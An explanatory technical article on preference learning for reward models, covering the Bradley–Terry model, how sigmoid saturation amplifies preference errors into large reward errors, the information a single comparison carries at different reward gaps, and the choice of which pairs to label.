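# Error propagation through reward models and where to direct labelling effort in preference learning

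## Learning a reward model from comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use reward models when nobody can write a formula for the quality they want, such as the tone of an answer or the usefulness of a summary. People choose the better output in each of a set of pairs. A training procedure fits scores to those choices, and a second procedure adjusts the AI system so that its outputs score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

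The reward model's scores are learned from a limited number of human choices, some of them careless or mistaken. The scores therefore contain errors, which a system trained on them can learn. Researchers try to trace these errors from the labels to the scores to the system's behaviour, and to work out which comparisons people should label to reduce them.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern version of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that better fitted a short description of the task, typically in three to five seconds. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

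Language-model developers later adopted the method, and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. It is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check (Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Automatic checks suit mathematics and code, but they do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone (Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). Developers still need preference labels for those qualities.

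### From a choice to a policy

The procedure starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and in this role it is called the policy.

1. Developers take a prompt x and sample two responses to it, preferably from the model in training or a close relative.
2. A person reads both responses and chooses one. Many interfaces offer a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers usually reduce the answer to a plain choice before training.
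3. Developers fit the reward model r(x, y), where y is a response. Typically they take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjust the whole until the numbers account for the recorded choices.
4. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or reference policy.

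Developers ask for comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal answer or give an absolute score. The label records only which answer is better, even when both are wrong.

Step 4 has a compact mathematical form. Write π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy. Training looks for the π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

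where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence, the second term, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the strength of the penalty: a large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small β means harder optimisation of the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the main reason for having the penalty at all, which is that the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses people have labelled. The objective also has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Rewards thus enter the policy through an exponential, and a smaller β magnifies them.

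### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Step 3 needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which others have since used to rank sports teams. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and it beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, p_i = e^(r_i), turns this into

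P(first response preferred) = σ(Δ), with σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

Here Δ is the reward gap, the first response's reward minus the second's, and σ is the sigmoid function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The curve flattens as the gap grows, an effect known as saturation. Any function that turns a gap into a probability is called a link function, and the sigmoid is the most common choice.

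Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood: they look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average of a loss,

loss = −log σ(Δ),

where Δ now stands for the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's.

Suppose a reward model scores the first response in a pair 1 point higher than the second. If the labeller also picks the first response, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. If the labeller picks the second, the gap in scores changes sign and the loss is −log σ(−1), or 1.31. A reward model that gave both responses the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way.

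The slope of the loss matters more for training than its height. At a predicted gap of 1, a label that agrees with the prediction pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27, and a label that disagrees pushes it down with a force of 0.73. If the true gap is also 1, about 73 labellers in 100 will agree and 27 will disagree, so the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 ≈ 27 × 0.73) and the estimate does not change. Disagreement among labellers is therefore not always a defect in the data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of disagreement determines the size of the gap. If all the labels on a pair agree, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, and no finite gap fits best.

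A reward model can learn even though most pairs get a single label, because it does not have to treat every response separately. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues set out, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from the text, and fitting the weights amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. A label on one pair, whether correct or mistaken, then shifts the predicted reward gap on every other pair with similar features.

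### Only gaps count

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so no number of comparisons can identify their absolute level. For example, scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choice as scores of 103 and 102. Christiano and colleagues set the level by convention, normalizing their learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

When both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, the comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, not just one overall constant. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term f(x) that depends on the prompt. They state that equivalent rewards imply the same choice probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy. The second result follows from the exact solution above, because adding f(x) multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities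 are normalized.

A raw score therefore means little by itself. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Some apparent errors are also harmless. A reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by 50 points is exactly as good for training a policy as the same model without that offset. Only errors in the score differences between responses to the same prompt can do damage.

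Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, relies on the same cancellation. It trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model, using the Bradley–Terry loss with β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward. At the optimum, this expression differs from the true reward by a term that depends only on the prompt, so the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, and hence the predicted choices, are the same.

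### Where the errors come from

A reward model can be wrong because it has too few labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. A public chatbot leaderboard had compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million matches, or over 26,000 matches per model. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears in one comparison, so 1,000 responses have only 500 labels. Estimating 1,000 separate scores from random comparisons would take on the order of N log N labels, which is several thousand. The reward model makes up for the missing labels by extrapolating from features that the responses share.

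Labels can also be random, because people misread, get tired or click the wrong button. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates of the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets, ranging from slight to nearly 50%, where labels would be no better than coin flips. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because a correct label on a close pair will often look like a mistake. The paper also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, so the noise is uneven across the data.

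Other labels are wrong in a consistent direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the examples of a preference for longer answers and for fluent but false ones. Random mistakes tend to average out over a large dataset, but a reward model fitted to biased labels will learn the bias, and more labels from the same people will mostly repeat it.

The Bradley–Terry model of how people choose may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to it: every response has a fixed utility, each labeller perceives that utility with some personal bias and picks whichever response seems better, and the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution. If the differences are Gaussian instead, the link function changes and the result is Thurstone's older model of choice. Under Bradley–Terry, labellers make almost no mistakes when one option is far better,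 but real people still make them. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, however large the gap between the options.

That correction can have a large effect on the estimated gap. With a true gap of 5, the plain sigmoid predicts that 99.3% of labels will favour the better response. If 10% of answers are random, the figure falls to 94.4%, and fitting the uncorrected Bradley–Terry model to unlimited labels for that pair would give an estimated gap of 2.8.

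Finally, training changes the policy, which can then produce responses that were rare or absent in the labelled dataset (a distribution shift). The reward model's scores for these responses can be wrong because few or no labels constrain them.

### Scarce labels, and two ways to spend them

More labels would help with some of this, but human labels are expensive and take time to collect. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000. Labels also become less useful as the model changes, because the most useful comparisons involve responses from the current model or one closely related to it. In specialised fields, labels are even harder to get. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao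 and Jun, 2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where a single label may need an expert's careful judgment.

AI labels ease the shortage of human labels but do not fully replace them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic data have low noise and high bias. Switching to AI labels therefore reduces random errors but quite possibly increases systematic ones.

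Most preference datasets are collected passively, meaning that a fixed rule decides what to label without using the reward model's current estimates. The simplest rule, random labelling, picks pairs at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate one that samples four responses, has a judge score them all, and pairs the best with a random one of the other three. Such a rule treats every prompt the same way, even when the reward model can already predict the label with near certainty.

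Active collection uses the reward model's predictions to choose which pairs to label. In Melikidze and colleagues' system, each round begins with a batch of prompts and a varied set of candidate responses. The reward model predicts a score and an uncertainty range for each candidate. A formula called an acquisition rule uses these predictions to pick one pair per prompt. A judge (an AI model in their experiments) labels each pair, and the developers retrain the reward model on all the labels so far before the next round. Zhao and Jun state the premise of all such schemes: some pairs are more informative than others.

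Choosing which pairs to label does not always improve results. Christiano and colleagues tried active selection in 2017. They trained several reward models on different resamplings of the data and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This made the results worse on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and wanted a rule based on the expected value of the information in each label.

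Anyone with a limited labelling budget has to work out which errors in the reward model affect the policy and which labels would correct them. An error that shifts the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount never affects the policy. Underestimating the reward of a response so bad that the policy would avoid it anyway has almost no effect, but an error of the same size in the difference between two likely responses' rewards may change what the system does. If a reward model is biased towards long answers, a thousand more labels from people who favour long answers will not correct it.

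## How reward error and preference error convert through the sigmoid

A reward model can be wrong about the reward gap between two responses and about the probability that people will prefer one to the other. Labels give evidence only about the probabilities, but policy training uses the rewards, so estimating how much damage a labelling error can do requires converting between the two kinds of error. The conversion factor is the slope of the sigmoid, σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), where Δ is the reward gap. This slope varies by a factor of thousands between a near-tie, where the gap is close to zero, and a one-sided comparison.

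### From reward error to preference error

Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is Δ and the reward model's gap is Δ + ε. The predicted preference probability is then off by σ(Δ + ε) − σ(Δ), which is about σ′(Δ)·ε when ε is small. By the mean value theorem, the error is exactly σ′(c)·ε for some c between Δ and Δ + ε. The slope σ′ = σ(1 − σ) has a maximum of 1/4, reached when σ = 1/2, so the error in probability is at most a quarter of the error in the gap, in absolute value.

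At a reward gap of 0, overestimating the gap by 1 raises the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.73. This change of 0.23 is close to the maximum of 0.25 per unit of error. At a gap of 4, the same error raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993. Underestimating that gap by 1 lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.953, more than twice the change from overestimating it, because the sigmoid is steeper below 4 than above it.

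*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a lemma that bounds the average preference error by ¼·√(2·MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores on single responses. If a typical score is off by 0.5, predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.18 on average. The factor of √2 suits errors that are unrelated across the two responses. In the worst case, the model overrates one response and underrates the other by the same amount, so the gap between their scores is off by twice the individual error and the bound rises to 0.25.

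Either way, accurate rewards guarantee accurate predictions of people's choices. The reverse does not hold.

### From preference error to reward error

The inverse sigmoid converts a preference probability p into a reward gap Δ = log(p/(1 − p)). Its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), or 1/σ′(Δ), so a small error δ in the probability becomes a reward error of about δ/σ′(Δ). This error has no upper limit, because σ′(Δ) approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

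| Reward gap Δ | Probability σ(Δ) | Slope σ′(Δ) | Inverse slope 1/σ′(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 57 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.00247 | 405 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | about 22,000 |

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili et al., 2025) gives the values at the two ends of this table. The inverse slope is close to 4 when two options are nearly equal, and it can exceed 22,028 when rewards range from −5 to 5. At large gaps the slope is close to e^(−|Δ|), so with each extra unit of gap, the same small preference error converts to a reward error about 2.7 times larger.

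Moving a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.51 shifts the implied reward gap by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 shifts the gap by 0.70. If 100 people label the same pair, going from two dissenters to one produces the larger shift. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 2.3, and at a probability of 1 the gap is infinite. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes how, in DPO, if one response always wins, the best-fitting policy gives the loser a probability of zero, however strong the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

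Certain or near-certain preferences arise in ordinary tasks. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of questions with a single correct answer, where a right response beats a wrong one almost every time. For the backward conversion, they write that reward error is approximately preference error divided by the sigmoid's slope. They attribute to this conversion the fact that the number of labels called for by earlier theory grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

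A large reward error barely changes the predicted probability only if the true gap and the estimated gap lie on the same flat part of the sigmoid. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which the true reward and the estimate both clearly favour the same option, so both probabilities are close to 1. If the true gap is 5 and the model estimates 12, the reward error is 7 but the predicted probability is off by only 0.7 percentage points. If the true gap is 1 and the model estimates 8, the same reward error makes the prediction wrong by 27 points, which a modest number of labels on that pair would expose.

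A lemma in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) makes this precise. Suppose one gap is at most a in size and the other at most b. The reward error is then at most the preference error multiplied by

5.09 · max(|b − a|, 1) · e^(min(a, b)).

The multiplier from preference error to reward error grows exponentially only with the smaller of the two limits. If true gaps never exceed 2 but the model's gaps may reach 10, the multiplier is about 300, compared with about 22,000 at the steepest part of the inverse curve. A reward model that wildly exaggerates a modest preference will therefore have a noticeable preference error, but one that exaggerates a strong preference may not.

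### How hidden errors surface in other pairs

Errors in the size of a large reward gap can matter because the same scores also determine the gaps between other responses, some of which are nearly tied.

Suppose one prompt has three responses, a bad answer with a true reward of 0 and two good answers, A and B, with true rewards of 6 and 7. A reward model scores them 0, 8 and 5. It predicts a 99.97% probability that people prefer A to the bad answer, when the true probability is 99.75%. For B against the bad answer, it predicts 99.33%, when the true probability is 99.91%. Both predictions are within 0.6 percentage points of the truth. But the model predicts a 95% probability that people prefer A to B, when the true probability is 27%.

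Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work out how sensitive one preference is to others. Write p_ij for the probability that people prefer response i to response j. Gaps add up, so the gap between i and j is the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j. Converting two known probabilities to gaps, adding them and converting back gives

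p_ij = 1 / (1 + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj) / (p_ik · p_kj)).

In terms of odds this is just multiplication: the odds of i over j are the odds of i over k times the odds of k over j. The derivative is

∂p_ij/∂p_ik = p_kj(1 − p_kj) / (p_ik + p_kj − 2·p_ik·p_kj − 1)².

It also equals σ′(Δ_ij)/σ′(Δ_ik), which is a backward conversion on the pair (i, k) followed by a forward conversion on (i, j). Dividing by the small slope of the saturated pair (i, k) turns a tiny preference error into a large reward error, and multiplying by the larger slope of the near-tie (i, j) converts that back into a preference error. When i and j are exactly tied and both beat k by a gap of 4, the resulting error in p_ij is about 14 times the error in p_ik. At a gap of 6, it is about 100 times as large.

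In one paper's numerical example, a dataset has p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.02, so both i and j nearly always beat k. Two reward models trained on it reproduce the 0.02 exactly but miss the 0.99 by about 0.01 in opposite directions, one learning 0.9999 and the other 0.9801. The paper reports that the first model then gives p_ij ≈ 0.96 and the second 0.50.

The first of these figures should be 0.995, because odds of 9,999 to 1 multiplied by odds of 1 to 49 come to about 204 to 1. (A later passage in the paper gives 0.95 for the same case, and Xu and Kankanhalli's 2025 conference version keeps 0.96.) The second figure is right. With the correction, the effect is larger than the paper reports, since two models that differ by two percentage points on a labelled pair differ by almost 50 on an unlabelled one. The dataset's probabilities imply 0.67 for the unlabelled pair. Both models have the same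 size of error in p_ik, but the first model's reward gap is 4.6 too large and the second's is only 0.70 too small.

Xu and Kankanhalli compute the share of all possible combinations of p_ik and p_kj for which the derivative exceeds a given threshold. By their formula, it exceeds 2 in about 7% of combinations and 10 in about 0.3%. They call these regions not negligible. The calculation treats every combination as equally likely, but a real dataset could have far more or far fewer sensitive ones. For example, most combinations would be sensitive in a dataset that compared many good responses only with bad ones.

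The theorem shows that the sensitivity has no upper limit for the sigmoid or any other symmetric link that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. It assumes that each response has a single score. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can account for their choices and the result does not apply.

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them. The share of examples in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no example compared the first with the third. They then asked each trained model 200 times whether it preferred the first animal or the third. Comparatively small changes in the training data moved the answers from almost never choosing the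 first animal to almost always choosing it.

The experiment only weakly supports the formula. With the first probability fixed at 0.99, the formula predicts that nearly all the change happens in a single step, as the second probability rises from 0 to 0.05 and the predicted preference jumps from 0 to 0.84. The authors acknowledge that some of the large swings fell outside the sensitive region, and suggest the language model's existing biases and optimisation difficulties as causes. The experiment shows that preferences on unlabelled pairs can be unstable, but not that saturation is the main reason.

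They think developers face a trade-off between representing strong preferences faithfully, which makes predictions elsewhere fragile, and deliberately weakening those preferences. They also suggest asking people to rank three or more responses at a time, since the sensitive region is smaller for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It is unclear how much this would help, because the smaller region is for the probability of a whole ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability that one response is preferred to another is still the sigmoid of their reward gap.

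### Other link functions

The conversion rates depend on the link. The main alternative to the sigmoid is the Gaussian or probit link, from Thurstone's model of choice. As *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets it out, each response's perceived reward varies from one judgment to the next with a normal distribution, and the probability of preferring i to j is

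Φ((u_i − u_j)/√(s_i² + s_j²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the u's are average rewards and the s's are standard deviations.

The linear link, used in *Factored Bandits* (2018), maps a reward gap Δ between −1 and 1 to a preference probability of (1 + Δ)/2. Its slope is 1/2 everywhere, so it never saturates, but it works only if no gap can fall outside that range. Stretching it to cover a reward range of R_max gives a constant slope of 1/(2·R_max).

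A third option keeps the sigmoid and adds a fixed rate α of random answers:

P(first response preferred) = α/2 + (1 − α)·σ(Δ).

Christiano and colleagues used this link with α = 0.1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain how they chose that value, and fits α to the data instead. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same link to choices made by language models, assuming that the models choose at random when a choice is difficult.

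The table gives the inverse slope, which is the factor by which a small preference error is multiplied when converted to reward. The probit column uses a scale that matches the sigmoid's slope at a gap of 0, and the linear column assumes a reward range of 10.

| Reward gap Δ | Sigmoid | Probit | Linear | Sigmoid with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 20 | 10.6 |
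| 4 | 57 | 93 | 20 | 63 |
| 6 | 405 | 4,700 | 20 | 450 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.3 billion | 20 | 24,000 |

Near a tie, the choice between sigmoid and probit hardly matters. In *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) calculate that for gaps between −1 and 1, with each link at its standard scale, the slope ranges from 0.20 to 0.25 for the sigmoid and from 0.24 to 0.40 for the probit, and is 0.5 throughout for the linear link. At large gaps, the same preference error converts to a much larger reward error under the probit than under the sigmoid, because the probit's slope shrinks exponentially with the square of the gap.

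If the model assumes that 10% of answers are random (α = 0.1), predicted probabilities can only lie between 0.05 and 0.95, so the curve flattens at a lower probability. Moving a probability from 0.93 to 0.94 then shifts the implied gap by 0.70, compared with 0.16 under the plain sigmoid. However, this assumption also makes training more robust to mistaken labels. Under the plain sigmoid, a label that contradicts a predicted gap of 10 has a loss of 10 and pushes the gap down with almost the maximum force of 1. With 10% random answers, the loss is 3.0 and the force is less than 0.001, because chance can explain the label. A label that reflects genuine disagreement has an equally small effect, so an overconfident prediction is harder to correct.

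Nobody knows the true link for human judgments, and assuming the wrong one distorts rewards even with unlimited labels. Suppose people's choices follow the linear link but the developers assume the sigmoid. True gaps of 0.45 and 0.90 produce probabilities of 0.725 and 0.95, which the sigmoid converts to gaps of 0.97 and 2.94. The second gap is really twice the first, but the estimate makes it about three times as large. The estimated gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If three items are spaced 0.45 apart, the two estimated steps add up to 1.94, but comparing the end points directly gives 2.94, so no set of scores fits all three pairs.

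Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the conversion. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, collects comparisons between the old and new policies' outputs, and takes a majority vote. It uses only the direction of the vote, so it needs the link to be increasing and symmetric but doesn't need its formula. Their guarantee depends on the link's slope at zero and not on its slope in the tails, which makes sense for a method that compares policies close to each other. The method discards information about how much better one policy is.

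### High accuracy with large reward errors

Developers mostly evaluate reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks the same way as the reference labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy using only the sign of each reward gap, so a model that doubled every gap would have the same accuracy. Checking the predicted probabilities as well would catch such errors in gap size on close pairs, but on saturated pairs the rewards remain poorly determined even when the probabilities match well.

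*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) examined how large the reward gap is when a reward model ranks a pair wrongly. A standard Bradley–Terry model, built on Llama-3.1-8B and tested on the RewardBench benchmark, made 433 errors. The average gap in favour of the wrong response was 3.8, and some gaps were as large as 20. The sigmoid converts a gap of 3.8 into 98% confidence in the wrong response. A version trained on graded labels, which record how much better one response is, made 282 errors with an average gap of 0.5. The two training methods need not put rewards on the same scale, so the smaller average gap is harder to interpret than the drop in the number of errors.

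*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if people's preferences can be observed only through comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering it implies. The paper proposes judging a reward model by its error in pairwise win rates rather than in rewards. This objection to measuring reward size has some force at large gaps, where the inferred gap depends heavily on the assumed link. A probability of 0.73 implies a gap of about 1 under either the sigmoid or the matched probit, but a probability of 0.999 implies 6.9 under the sigmoid and 4.9 under the probit.

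The same paper also proves that a small squared error in the rewards guarantees a small loss of true reward, but that a small win-rate error does not. Standard policy training uses the numerical scores whether or not they correspond to anything real. The reward model that scored three answers 0, 8 and 5 would have perfect accuracy on a benchmark that compared each good answer with the bad one, but a policy trained on its scores would still learn to favour the worse of the two good answers.

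## How much one comparison teaches at different reward gaps

If almost everyone prefers one response to another, one more vote for the favourite hardly changes the estimated reward gap. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much an observation adds to an estimate. For a comparison, it depends on the reward gap and on the features in which the two responses differ.

### The information in one label

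In a linear reward model, a response's reward is w·φ(x, y), with features φ and weights w. Write z for the first response's features minus the second's, so that the reward gap is Δ = w·z. Let c be 1 if the labeller picks the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is

c·log σ(Δ) + (1 − c)·log(1 − σ(Δ)).

Differentiating this with respect to the weights gives (c − σ(Δ))·z, the direction and strength with which the label pulls on the weights. At the true weights the pulls average zero, because c is 1 a fraction σ(Δ) of the time. Fisher information is the average of the pull multiplied by its own transpose. The average of (c − σ(Δ))² is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so the information in one comparison is

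σ′(Δ)·zzᵀ.

Information adds up over independent labels, and with enough labels, the inverse of the total is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies this standard result to reward models, and several rules for choosing pairs are based on it. The formula for a pair's information does not contain c, so developers can calculate it before anyone labels the pair, but they have to use the current model's estimate of Δ.

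The slope σ′(Δ) measures how uncertain the choice is. Shen and colleagues compare a one-sided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

The matrix zzᵀ identifies the direction in feature space that the comparison measures. If two answers are equally long, the label gives no direct information about how much people value length. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so estimating every weight from labels alone would take at least 4,096 comparisons, each measuring a new direction.

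How much a comparison teaches also depends on the square of the length of z. Suppose the reward is a single feature times a weight of 2.

- Two responses that differ by 0.1 in the feature have a gap of 0.2, and a label on them has information 0.2475 × 0.1² ≈ 0.0025.
- Two responses that differ by 2 have a gap of 4, and a label has information 0.0177 × 2² ≈ 0.071.
- Two responses that differ by 1.2 have a gap of 2.4, and a label has information 0.0763 × 1.2² ≈ 0.110, the most that any pair can offer here.

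The near-tie is the least informative of the three because its two responses are almost identical. The best pair for estimating this weight is one on which about 92% of people agree.

A near-tie can be very informative when the responses differ a lot in ways that cancel out. If one answer is much more accurate, the other is much shorter, and people split evenly between them, the labels show how much accuracy people will give up for brevity.

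### Measuring the size of a gap

Each label on a single pair provides information σ′(Δ) about that pair's reward gap Δ. After n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·σ′(Δ)), so a standard error of 0.25 takes 16/σ′(Δ) labels. This is 64 labels at a gap of 0, 152 at a gap of 2, 906 at a gap of 4 and about 6,500 at a gap of 6.

At large gaps, nearly all the information comes from the few labellers who prefer the worse response. At a gap of 6, about one labeller in 400 does so, which gives about 16 dissenters in 6,500 labels. It takes only 906 labels to get about 16 dissenters at a gap of 4. The standard error of a large gap's estimate is close to one divided by the square root of the number of dissenters, so it is about 1/√16, or 0.25, in both cases.

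In a linear model, labels spread across pairs with the same feature difference are as useful as the same number of labels on one pair.

### Settling which response is better

Developers often need only the order of responses by reward. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick out good responses can be any increasing transformation of the true reward. This is true for choosing the best of several candidates, but not for training with a KL penalty.

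A simple test for the order is to collect n labels and see whether the winner's share exceeds one half by two standard errors. If people were really indifferent, the standard error of the share would be 1/(2√n). Setting σ(Δ) − 1/2 equal to twice that gives

n = 1/(σ(Δ) − 1/2)².

| Reward gap | Labels to measure the gap to ±0.25 | Labels to settle the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 81 | 19 |
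| 2 | 152 | 7 |
| 4 | 906 | 4 |

At these counts, the expected result is exactly on the threshold, so the test succeeds only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly twice as many labels. Simply choosing the response the majority prefers succeeds more often. With 19 labels at a gap of 1, the majority picks the worse response about 1.5% of the time.

As one column increases, the other decreases. After 64 labels on a pair with a true gap of 0.1, developers know that the gap is probably between −0.4 and 0.6. This is a good measurement of the gap's size, but it doesn't establish which response is better. A few labels on a pair with a gap of 4 are enough to establish that, but they give almost no information about the size of the gap.

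Near-ties therefore take the most labels to order correctly, but getting them wrong loses little reward. Choosing the worse response when the gap is 0.1 loses 0.1 of reward. Someone who follows a single label loses Δ·σ(−Δ) on average, which is 0.05 at a gap of 0.1, 0.28 at a gap of 1.3 and 0.07 at a gap of 4. The average loss is largest at moderate gaps, where errors are both fairly common and fairly large.

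*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) bases its analysis of accuracy on the same point, that a reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap. The paper tests this on 16 artificial items with known scores between −1 and 1. One model learned from comparisons based on the original scores, and another from comparisons based on evenly spaced scores in the same order, which removed the nearest ties. When labels were few, the model trained with even spacing was much more accurate, with most of the gain on the pairs that had originally been closest. Its advantage shrank as labels accumulated.

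Larger reward gaps do not guarantee better rankings, because the labelled pairs may not cover the differences that matter in the test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which they describe as emphasising safety, had larger average gaps than the one trained on SHP (10.8 against 8.8) but lower accuracy (74% against 78%). They attribute this to SHP's better coverage of the differences that appear in the test pairs. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82%. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of gap size, coverage and subject matter.

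### When an even split hides a large gap

The claim that mistakes on near-ties do little harm assumes that labellers split evenly only when the gap is small. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers labellers who overlook part of the difference between two responses, for example a subtle error in a fluent answer. In the simplest version of the model, the probability q of preferring the first response is σ(a·Δ), where a measures attention and Δ is the gap that the labeller would perceive after careful thought. The information that a label gives about Δ is then a²·q(1 − q).

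If the true gap is 3 but attention is only 0.1, people prefer the better response 57% of the time, as if the gap were 0.3. Settling the order then takes about 180 labels instead of 5, and getting it wrong loses 3 units of reward. If attention is zero, each label is a coin flip and gives no information about the gap.

Xing proves that any test with an error rate of at most ε needs at least 4(1 − 2ε)²/(aΔ)² labels. For a·Δ = 0.1 and an error rate of 2.5%, this is about 360, and majority voting needs roughly four times as many. The labels alone cannot distinguish a small gap from low attention, because they depend on both only through the product a·Δ. More labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of that product more precise. Giving labellers more time or better tools could raise attention, but Xing gives a mathematical argument and does not test how much either would help.

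### What each label does during training

Reward models learn by gradient descent, so a label's influence also depends on the model's current prediction. If the model scores the chosen response Δ higher than the rejected one, the label pushes the gap up with a gradient of size σ(−Δ). This is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. Easy pairs therefore have little effect on training once the model has learned them.

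A label that contradicts the prediction pushes the reward gap down with a gradient of magnitude σ(Δ), which is 0.9975 at a gap of 6. This is e^Δ times the magnitude for an agreeing label, so one contradictory label at that gap offsets about 400 agreeing ones. If the true gap is 6, about one label in 400 contradicts the prediction, and the gradients cancel on average. But the gradient is the same whether the model has ordered the pair wrongly or the labeller has misclicked. If the true gap is 6 and one labeller in 100 misclicks, mistaken labels outnumber genuine disagreements four to one.

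DPO uses the same weighting. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the language model's output degenerate.

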